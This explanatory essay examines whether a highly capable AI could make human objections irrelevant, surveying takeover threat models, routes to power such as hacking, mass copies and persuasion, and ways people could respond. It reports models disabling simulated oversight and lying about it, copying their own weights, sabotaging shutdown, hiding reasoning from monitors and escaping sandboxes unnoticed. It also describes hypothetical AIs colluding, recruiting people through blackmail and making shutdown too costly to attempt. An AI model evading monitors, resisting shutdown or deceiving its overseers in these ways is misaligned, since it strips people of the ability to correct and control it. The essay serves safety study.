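# Could a sufficiently capable AI make human objections irrelevant? The argument from domination and what it means for AI safety

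## What the argument says

The argument from domination claims that people's objections to AI matter in practice only while someone can enforce them, and that an AI far more capable than the objectors could defeat every means of enforcement people have. An objection is "irrelevant" in this sense when it changes nothing about what happens, even if it is right. For example, villagers who object to a dam that will flood their houses may be correct about the flood, the law and the compensation they are due, but if no court, official or strike can stop the builders, the dam will still flood their houses.

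The argument predicts that humanity's objections would be irrelevant in the practical sense, meaning that they would not affect what happens. People easily confuse this with moral irrelevance. They may take the claim as contempt for those objections, or as the doctrine that might makes right, and reject the argument on moral grounds, but such grounds don't show that the prediction is wrong. The prediction also doesn't imply that the stronger party would be entitled to anything.

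### The steps

1. An objection affects what an AI does only through some means of enforcement, or because the AI or the people controlling it choose to heed the objection.
2. A sufficiently capable AI could defeat all the means of enforcement together.
3. The AI, or the people directing it, might have reason to do so.
4. Objections would then count only if the powerful party chose to heed them.

A means of enforcement is anything that makes an objection count in practice: switching a system off, invoking the law, withholding work or trade, using force, or getting help from other AI systems. Step 1 is nearly a truism if "heed" is read broadly, so that an AI heeds an objection when someone persuades it or when the objection reached it earlier through its training.

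The argument depends mostly on step 2, where the word "together" matters. Suppose an AI can copy itself to places its developer's off switch can't reach, but still runs on electricity that people supply and hardware that people repair. It has defeated one means of enforcement but not the others. A critic of the argument needs to find only one means, or one combination of means, that would still work.

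Step 4 follows from steps 1 and 2 without any assumption about motives. If a party could defeat every means of enforcement, then any enforcement that still seems to work does so only because that party allows it, and allowing it is a kind of heeding. On one philosophical theory of freedom, people subject to such a party are dominated even if it never uses its power over them. Step 3 matters only for whether the objectors should expect to lose.

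For AI safety, the argument implies that whatever makes the AI heed people must be in place before they lose the power to enforce anything. Until then, developers who find a fault in a model's goals can retrain the model, but afterwards they would need its cooperation, which it might refuse because of that same fault. Legal limits on the people who control such an AI must also come early, since they would do little once those people can ignore courts. The point at which enforcement becomes impossible might pass without anyone noticing.

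The argument includes no date, probability or specific level of capability, so a reader can accept it as a conditional and still doubt that anyone will build such a system. The AI could be hostile, indifferent to people, or fond of them and sure it knows better. Those who expect society, markets and law to absorb AI while people stay in control mostly deny step 2, or deny that its conditions will ever be met.

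### Capability, power and control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, defines capabilities as the tasks something can perform and how competently it can perform them. Power is the ability to bring about outcomes in the world, including against opposition, and it depends on resources and access as well as capability. The report's discussion of where people deploy AI illustrates the difference, since a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. Step 2 therefore contains an inference from a system's capabilities to its power to bring about outcomes when others resist, and that inference needs its own support.

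Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers most often assert step 2 about superintelligence, but the argument does not require it. A less capable system might be enough if it had a great deal of access or a government's backing.

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its developers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but was not the one they intended. The error was harmless in a game, but no one could correct a similar error in a system that no one could overrule.

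Misalignment can lead to step 3, but so can people directing an obedient AI against other people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion partly by this distinction. According to the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence keeps control of it and overwhelms everyone else. According to the extinction doctrine, nobody keeps control, and humanity dies out or permanently loses its power. The two camps largely agree about how fast and how far AI will develop, but disagree about whether its operators could keep control of it. The practical result is similar for everyone outside the winning party. Adherents of the third position, the replacement doctrine, expect AI to take over many human tasks without giving any single actor the military technology to prevail over all others, so they reject step 2.

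The position described in step 2 is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* points out that Bostrom distinguished having this advantage from being willing to use it, as steps 2 and 3 do. The essay rejects the distinction because a weapon an actor would never use can hardly count. It proposes that an actor has the advantage only if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop all others from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. That seems sensible for predicting what a particular state will do, but Bostrom's version fits the argument from domination better, because the objectors' position depends on what the other side could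 do to them.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised early reservations about the concept in an online discussion that KatjaGrace (2014) opened with *Superintelligence 7*. He agreed that very fast changes in capability could produce such an advantage, especially if they surprised the world. Without such rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional, and he thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to lose its assets to force than to steal the world's resources and get away with it.

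Loss of control is a related idea with a different scope. Bengio and colleagues use it for scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only through enormous sacrifice, or not at all. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its classification of incidents on this distinction. If people could still regain control, even through enormous sacrifice, their objections keep some force, so only the impossible cases match step 4. Such cases need not end in extinction; the same paper mentions futures in which humanity survives at the margins.

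Bengio and colleagues focus on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control. They set aside passive loss of control, in which people gradually lose control by relying heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both, and adds that people could deliberately cause a loss of control by releasing highly autonomous systems.

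Loss of control and domination can also occur separately. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, if there is enough disruption. In that world nobody can enforce objections, but there is also no powerful party to heed them, so step 4 does not describe it. A government could instead have a decisive strategic advantage and a perfectly obedient AI. Nobody would have lost control by the definition Bengio and colleagues use, yet the objections of everyone outside that government would count only if it chose to listen.

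### How close AI systems were in early 2026

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues named three conditions for a loss-of-control scenario: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity to do so. The capabilities they listed include planning, deception, persuasion, evading oversight, and self-replication. They judged that AI systems showed early signs of these capabilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control".

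The evidence Bengio and colleagues cited came mostly from laboratories. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and made false statements about what they had done when researchers confronted them. In at least one study, a model given the opportunity copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) to new servers. But models could not reliably complete key steps of replication in realistic conditions, such as passing the identity checks for buying cloud computing. Agents also lost track of long tasks. Bengio and colleagues stressed that a real loss of control would require AI systems to combine several of these abilities over long periods outside the laboratory.

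This verdict applied to the systems researchers had tested by then, and it was bound to date quickly. According to the same assessment, the length of tasks that agents could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, from August, still described current systems' abilities to undermine control as limited, though it cited evidence that the systems use them in certain scenarios. Some experts thought human extinction plausible, while others held that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

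### From Butler to Bostrom

The worry predates the computer. On 13 June 1863, the writer Samuel Butler addressed a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He asked readers to think seriously about the prospects of the human race beside machines that improved daily. In a line that IFLScience quotes, he raised the possibility that people might have bred a race of beings they had no power to destroy. This is an early version of step 4, in which people still object but can no longer act on their objections.

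Nine years later, Butler gave a longer version to a fictional author in his satirical novel *Erewhon*. This author reasons that most people will accept any arrangement that brings them better food and clothing at a lower price, and so "our bondage will steal upon us noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches". People and machines never come to a fight. He also considers getting rid of all machinery but decides it is too late, because without it people would be extinct in six weeks. He recommends destroying as many machines as people can spare, and the inhabitants of Erewhon destroy most of theirs. In this version, people can't switch off all the machines because they depend on them to survive, which requires neither malice nor much intelligence from the machines.

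Alan Turing discussed the novel *Erewhon* in a 1951 talk. He suggested that once machine thinking had started, it would soon surpass human powers, and that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control" in the way the novel mentions. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that the machines in the novel never take control. In another broadcast that year, Turing said people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but he thought the species would still feel humbled. Scholars disagree about how much of this he meant as satire.

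These early versions didn't explain how the gap could open too fast for anyone to close it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces that explanation to the statistician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing still more intelligent machines, and that the cycle could repeat until people were far behind. The novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in the 1990s, and from 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, warned that the process could end in human extinction. Bostrom wrote in 2005 about a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, and in 2014 described the advantage that would let someone create one.

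### How often people make the argument

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman interview podcast, in episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. By their rough count, 209 conclusions concerned existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. They then grouped the chains of premises behind these conclusions by the causal mechanism each relied on.

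The mechanism closest to the argument from domination is labelled "Intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable". In this mechanism, AI surpasses human intelligence, and a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent ones. Humans therefore cannot control it, negotiate with it or contest it, and the imbalance exposes them to manipulation, abuse and catastrophe. Only six chains, from four speakers, took this form. Several mechanisms that appeared more often share parts of it, and the optimists' mechanisms contradict one or another of its steps.

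| Mechanism | Chains | Speakers | Bearing on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable | 6 | 4 | Asserts step 2 |
| Misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity | 14 | 12 | Adds a motive for step 3 |
| Self-improving AI escapes human control | 10 | 10 | Reaches step 2 through self-improvement |
| Concentrated AI power enables authoritarian control | 7 | 7 | Puts people in the powerful position |
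| No credible near-term path to superintelligence | 10 | 10 | Doubts that step 2 will apply soon |
| AI without evolved drives lacks a motive to threaten | 6 | 5 | Denies step 3 for the AI itself |
| Human oversight and safeguards can manage the risk | 4 | 4 | Denies step 2 |
| Rivalry among diverse AIs creates checks | 3 | 2 | Denies step 2 |

Speakers in this material fairly rarely make the argument on its own, and more often add a motive or a human villain. The counts are small and cover only guests one host chose to invite, so they are weak evidence of how common the argument is among experts in general.

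Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic chains and judged that the conclusions could not both be true in 82 percent of them. They traced about 40 percent of these conflicts to disagreements about causes and 26 percent to disagreements about forecasts, compared with 11 percent to disagreements about values. One of their examples compares the AI researcher Yann LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about three parts of step 2: whether capability will increase gradually enough for safeguards to keep pace, whether well-behaved AI systems could be used against rogue ones, and whether the long record of countermeasures catching up with new technology is relevant to a failure that allows no second try.

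## How greater capability could become greater power

Step 2 of the argument holds only if an AI can turn its capabilities into power over people who resist it. Those who think this could happen usually describe some mix of six routes. An AI could run as an enormous number of copies, think faster than people, break into computers, develop weapons and other technology, make money, or persuade people to act for it. Success in one route can help with others. For example, an AI with money could rent computers to run more copies of itself. But each route also requires something from the outside world that people might be able to withhold.

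### Copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent, because it could match people in numbers and resources. He supposed that around 2036 someone builds an AI that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. His figures for the computation it would need rely on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which bases its estimates partly on comparison with the human brain. On those figures, training the system would take 10³⁰ basic operations, and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million copies for a year.

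That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 percent of the world's 5 billion people of working age, which is within Karnofsky's range of 5 to 10 percent. He treats this number as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to run more copies on the hardware they have.

The result depends almost entirely on the ratio between the cost of training and the cost of running, as other inputs show:

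| Operations to train | Operations per second to run one copy | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ (Karnofsky) | 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky) | 317 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| 10²⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 3 million |
| 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 32,000 |

Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, and that training takes ten times the computing power that Cotra's central estimate makes available for training in 2036. Using Cotra's central estimates for both gives about 3 million copies, which is closer to the size of the US military than to 100 times its size. Karnofsky notes, however, that Cotra's full central forecast gives more copies than his own figures do, because in that forecast human-level AI arrives later and after a larger training run.

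A breakthrough that cut the computing power needed to train the system by a factor of 10,000, without changing how much is needed to run it, would reduce the number to about 32,000. But many more organisations could then build the system, and a company with many computers could run copies on all of them, even if it had needed only a few for training.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train an AI will be able to run millions of copies of it, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. One million copies at 10 times human speed would do as much work as 10 million people, and 5 million at 100 times human speed would match 500 million. These totals overlap with Karnofsky's, but Amodei envisions fewer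 workers, each far more able. He thinks such a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

Numbers on this scale matter only if the copies work towards the same end. Karnofsky assumes they do. He asks what would happen if AI systems coordinated to overthrow humanity, and leaves their reasons for another time. He argues that the balance of power some people expect among the many companies and governments with AI doesn't help if the AIs side with each other against people. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, is less sure that AIs would side with each other. There might be billions of competent AI agents by the time a superintelligence appears, and developers might not need to align them perfectly to prevent widespread collusion.

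People could also choose to run very few human-level AIs. Karnofsky worries that this would leave most of the world's computers open to any AI that got loose, which the researcher Carl Shulman describes as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One AI could hack into enough computers to copy itself a few times, recruit a few people to rent more servers, and grow while looking like an ordinary trading firm. How likely that is depends a good deal on how well AI can hack.

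### Speed and long tasks

The switches in computer chips flip far faster than neurons fire, so machines could in principle think thousands of times faster than people. Speed helps most with work that is mainly thinking. Amodei accepts that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may limit how fast copies of an AI can work. If a project takes 10 days of thought and 90 days of waiting for experiments, an AI that thinks 100 times faster would still need just over 90 days.

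The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think speed is irrelevant in most areas of life. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they say people build narrow automated tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole. That seems right for a reactor, but an opponent, unlike a reactor, adapts to what people do. If it thinks 100 times faster than they do, it can prepare for many more of their responses, even if no single decision is urgent.

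Fast copies are also of limited use if they can't complete long jobs alone. The research organisation METR measures this ability with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. In February, Bengio and colleagues had cited a doubling time of seven months. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

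How useful a 50% success rate is to an AI depends on whether its plan allows retries. If a takeover required ten tasks in a row, each as long as the AI's time horizon, and allowed no second tries, the AI would have about a one in a thousand chance of succeeding. If failures went unnoticed, it could try again, or have a thousand copies try at once.

Models also did worse in METR's tests on tasks that a computer can't mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Taking power would presumably require many such judgements, such as deciding whom to trust or when to act, and a long time horizon on software tasks is weak evidence that a model would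 make them well.

### Hacking

An AI that can break into computers could gain money, secrets, servers to run on, and perhaps control of machines. To break in, it needs a network connection and flaws that nobody has fixed. Defenders can fix flaws, watch for intruders, and keep the most important systems off the network.

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks and has models attack them. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get all the way through a small, weakly defended network, finishing the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Eight months later, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described tests on a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs without human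 help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so 10,000 attempts would cost about $1.7 million. This is cheap for a criminal group and would be cheap for an AI with some income of its own. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

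The test favoured the attacker. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A security team might have noticed the intruder, since even the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The security company Irregular also found limits when it tested GPT-6 Astra's ability to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reported that the model solved 39 percent of the challenges rated "Hard", up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of those rated "Elite".

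These results make it much more plausible that an AI could obtain servers and money without permission. They provide less evidence about whether it could keep them once people started looking, or reach the systems that control weapons, which the simulated company did not have.

### Weapons and other technology

Inventing a weapon takes knowledge, but making one also takes materials, equipment and people or machines to handle them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagine an AI that gets all of these. It steals its own weights, gains access to biological laboratories, starts a pandemic, and later invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. In a Lawfare review, Kraus reads the story as a list of places to stop the AI. For example, tighter security at the AI company might have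 prevented the theft, and tighter security at the laboratories might have prevented the pandemic.

Kraus also doubts that research would go so fast. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to rely on simulations, extract far more from existing data than people have, design technology that works despite uncertainties, and use its earliest experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus grants that these methods could greatly speed up research, but thinks self-replicating factories might still be hard to invent, especially for an AI only moderately better than people.

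The best experiment so far on AI assistance in biology tested a much weaker kind of help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either mid-2025 AI models or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

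So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the trial shows that written advice from those models did not give most beginners a laboratory worker's skills. But an AI trying to build a weapon would look for experienced technicians who didn't know what they were making, or for automated laboratories, and the trial tested neither. The models were also more than a year old by the end of 2026.

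### Wealth

Karnofsky suggests that each copy of an AI might have the skills of an unusually well-paid person, such as a software engineer or a quantitative trader, and that together the copies might run a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. They could use their earnings to buy a site with servers and factories through human partners, so that people owned it on paper. Karnofsky thinks the site could grow until it had enough weapons and allies that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

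Multiplying today's top salaries by the number of copies probably exaggerates what the copies would earn. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that when people automate a task, its value tends to drop drastically compared with human labour. Hundreds of millions of new software engineers would push down the price of software, and traders who all spotted the same opportunity would soon compete away the profit. The copies could still earn an enormous amount in total.

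Wealth also depends on other people's cooperation in a way that stolen servers do not. Banks can freeze accounts, and a court can order a landlord to let officials in. Paul Christiano's doubt about economically dominant firms also applies to a wealthy AI, since others could take its assets by force. Money would help an AI most before anyone saw it as a threat, when it could still spend it on something harder to confiscate.

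### Persuasion

An AI without a body would need people to do physical work for it, at least until it had enough robots. Amodei points out that people already do plenty of work for others they have never met. Karnofsky says an AI could recruit people through manipulation, deception, blackmail or sincere promises of better treatment after the takeover.

The largest experiments on AI persuasion are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 2025), 76,977 people talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 percent more so. Both had more effect than tailoring messages to the individual or using a larger model. The models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information, and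 the changes that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

This is good evidence that chatbots can shift opinions, and that developers can make them better at it. But people lose nothing by changing their view of a policy in a survey. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They criticise an earlier evaluation because the most it asked of people was to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many do anyway. Someone who helped an AI hide from its owners, by contrast, could lose their job or go to prison.

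An AI might not have to be very persuasive if it could talk to enough people. If one person in 100,000 agreed to help, 100 million conversations would yield 1,000 helpers. But many of the others would report what they heard. Paying people would often be safer for the AI than persuading them, because employees who thought they worked for an ordinary company would have nothing to report.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

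None of these routes is certain to work, and a critic can find a weak point in each. Yudkowsky and Soares think we can predict that a superintelligence would win without knowing how, and the chapter *We'd Lose* in their book declines to say exactly how. They argue that a beginner playing Stockfish, a leading chess engine, can predict the result but not the engine's moves, because anyone who could predict those would play as well as the engine. They also compare the conflict to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army, whose weapons the cavalry could not have prepared for.

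A reviewer who disagrees with much of the book accepts this part. The review, The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, compares human plans for containing a superintelligence to five-year-olds' plans to steal cookies. Young children lie to one parent about what the other said, not realising that parents can text each other. They don't know enough to see which details will give them away, so they can't tell a good plan from a bad one.

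However, a beginner and Stockfish start with equal armies, whereas humanity would start a conflict with an AI with nearly all the land, factories and weapons. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes this objection in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*. He imagines a chess-playing superintelligence that has only its king and pawns. Even an unpractised player would beat it, he argues, because sometimes "there is no path to victory, no matter how smart you are".

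Chess players can measure how large a head start people need against a stronger computer opponent. Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, to play without some of its pieces, and strong players have faced these versions in public matches.

| Engine's handicap | Time for the human | Human side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura, then world no. 2 | Engine won 14–2 |
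| No rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Hikaru Nakamura | Engine won 9.5–4.5 |
| No queen | Bullet, faster than blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | Drawn match |
| No queen; human has no queenside knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, a top grandmaster | Xiong won 20–14 |
| No rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Players averaging a 2166 rating | Engine won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |

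*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports Nakamura's results, and *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) also reports the 14–2 loss. Nakamura had expected the missing rook to matter more than it did. Xiong was the only player to win the $300 prize for a winning score over 30 consecutive games, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Several other grandmasters failed, despite an advantage that would normally make their opponent resign.

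The slow games in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) show how much people gain from time to think. Playing without a rook, the engine performed at a rating of 2321 in slow games against club players and masters, but at 2909 in blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50. The organisers estimated that a person rated about 2400, the level of an international master, would be an even match for it in slow games. People had to play almost perfectly to beat the engine. In every game a person won, their accuracy was at least 97 percent, as measured by another engine.

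A weak player can beat the engine if its handicap is large enough. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess, won within about ten tries when the engine started without its bishops and knights. Hoel is therefore right that material can outweigh skill. But the handicap needed is much larger than most people would guess, and it depends on how good the weaker player is and how long that player has to think.

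Chess gives the engine advantages that an AI would not have in a real conflict. The developers trained the engine on games against programs that imitate human players, so it has had a lot of practice at exploiting human mistakes. An AI could not practise taking over the real world, and after one failed attempt people would be watching for another. Chess players also can't bring in extra pieces, stop the clock or ask for help. A player with an extra queen and a second engine to consult would win easily, and people in a conflict with one AI might well have other AIs on their side.

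Other differences favour the AI. Chess has a short, complete list of legal moves, and both players see the whole board. In the real world, a more capable side might discover a technology that the other side doesn't know is possible, or act without anyone noticing. The handicap can also change, so an AI could wait and gather resources before doing anything people would recognise as an attack. Odds chess is a counterexample to the claim that the side with more resources must win, but we can't use it to work out how large an advantage humanity would need.

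*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that even a small edge would be enough if it applied to nearly every decision. The essay roughly estimates that in the video game Dota 2, an extra 1,500 rating points triple a player's odds of winning a match. The best players are about eight such steps above the average, so their odds against an average player are 6,561 to 1. This arithmetic assumes equal starting positions, so it doesn't answer Hoel, but it explains how small advantages can add up to near-certain victory once resources are roughly equal.

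### Why capability might not be enough

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that people have it because of their technology. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate. If AI is another such technology, it makes people more powerful too, and the relevant comparison is between an AI and people who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to far outperform people at relatively few real-world tasks. In forecasting elections, for example, they think trained people are already close to the limit that chance places on accuracy.

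They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether people can stop capable systems from acquiring power. They would limit each system to the access it needs, audit it, and monitor what it does, rather than rely on its good intentions.

This objection depends on the AI remaining loyal to the people it helps. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess, a person working with an engine can hardly do better than defer to it. If more work came to resemble chess, people's power would depend largely on AI advice they could not check, and they would lose that power if the AI turned against them. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, saying that it involves classified capabilities and dynamics that need separate study. That is reasonable in an essay about the economy, but it leaves out the area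 where an AI might most directly acquire force.

Hoel's objection concerns resources rather than tools. He imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent must subdue every nation without dying. He compares it to a game of StarCraft in which the AI controls one drone and humanity's bases cover the rest of the map. He argues that thinking faster wouldn't speed up the game, and that the AI couldn't win by calculation, because human society is chaotic and nobody can reliably predict even next week's weather.

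One reader of Hoel's essay replied that you don't need to predict the weather if your plan works in any weather, and that people can often steer systems they can't predict. The same reader pointed out that Genghis Khan and Alexander came close to winning Hoel's game, though both began with vast resources. Another reader doubted that the AI would start with one drone, and thought people were more likely to hand over decisions voluntarily until they could no longer manage without it. Karnofsky's scenario starts the same way, with companies installing huge numbers of AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable. Hoel's case is strong against a single, isolated AI that attacks soon after its creation, but much weaker against systems that already run factories and drones when the conflict begins.

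Kraus argues that "intelligence is not the same as power". An AI would have to get past many obstacles, and people could add more, such as cheap, fast language models that check everything a more capable system writes for signs of malice. The Argument's reviewer doubts that people would maintain such defences. The United States has struggled even to keep its most valuable chips from its main rival, and people all over the world already run AI-written code on their own computers without checking it.

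In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025), researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not show that an AI would definitely be able to cause extinction in any of these ways, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet, but they could not rule it out either. They concluded that an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to keep itself running without people, and the ability to persuade or deceive people to avoid detection.

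Extinction would be much harder for an AI to cause than domination. People who survived a catastrophe on remote islands would keep humanity from going extinct, but they could not enforce an objection. An AI that wanted control could also do without two of RAND's four requirements for extinction. It would not need to want anyone dead, and it could leave people to maintain its power stations and computers, provided it could make their refusal harm them more than it harmed the AI.

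## What people could do in response, and where it could fail

People who object to what an AI is doing could switch it off, disconnect it from networks, go to court, refuse to work for it, attack its hardware, or use other AI systems against it. Each response requires people to notice the problem, agree on what to do, act in time, reach every copy of the AI that matters, and accept the losses the response causes. An AI could defeat a response by preventing any one of these. For example, a working off switch won't help if the AI can keep officials arguing until it has spread.

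### Noticing

Developers typically have one AI monitor another. The monitor reviews an agent's actions and the reasoning text the agent writes while planning (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests before models' release, many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

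A monitor can't read reasoning that a model never writes down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on a study, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models managed only six-minute problems. Recent models were also better at following researchers' instructions to leave specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

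The researchers also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complex actions. The newest model AISI tested had a success rate of 32 percent, lower than Mythos 5.2's 45 percent.

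These tests measure what models can do when instructed, not how often they hide things in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself. OpenAI also expects models' written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). Noticing, which every response depends on, is therefore one of the requirements most likely to fail.

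### Switching the system off

A developer that runs an AI on its own computers can switch it off, even if it runs in several data centres at once. This could fail if the AI copies itself out of the developer's reach, interferes with the off switch, or makes people reluctant to use it.

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, 2025) reported that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when instructed not to. They may have done this more because training rewards finishing tasks than because they aim to stay switched on, but an AI that resists shutdown for the sake of its task is still hard to stop. More reassuringly, as of December 2025 AISI had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate themselves, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming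 to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS.

People's reluctance to switch an AI off may become the larger problem, because switching it off does more harm as people come to depend on it. Suppose a hospital uses AI only to draft letters. Without it, the staff would have to work a few more hours a week. Ten years later, AI also schedules operations and checks prescriptions, and the pharmacists who used to do the checking have retired. The electricity company and the hospital's bank rely on the same AI. Switching it off could now kill patients. The hospital has a generator but couldn't buy fuel for long if payments stopped.

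People also need more evidence before they act if a shutdown would do more harm. Suppose officials think that leaving a dangerous AI running would kill 100,000 people, and that switching it off in time would save them all. If the shutdown itself would kill 100 people, it saves lives on average if the chance that the AI is dangerous exceeds 0.1 percent. If the shutdown would kill 20,000, that chance has to exceed 20 percent. An AI could therefore protect itself without interfering with the off switch, by being very useful and leaving people unsure whether it is dangerous.

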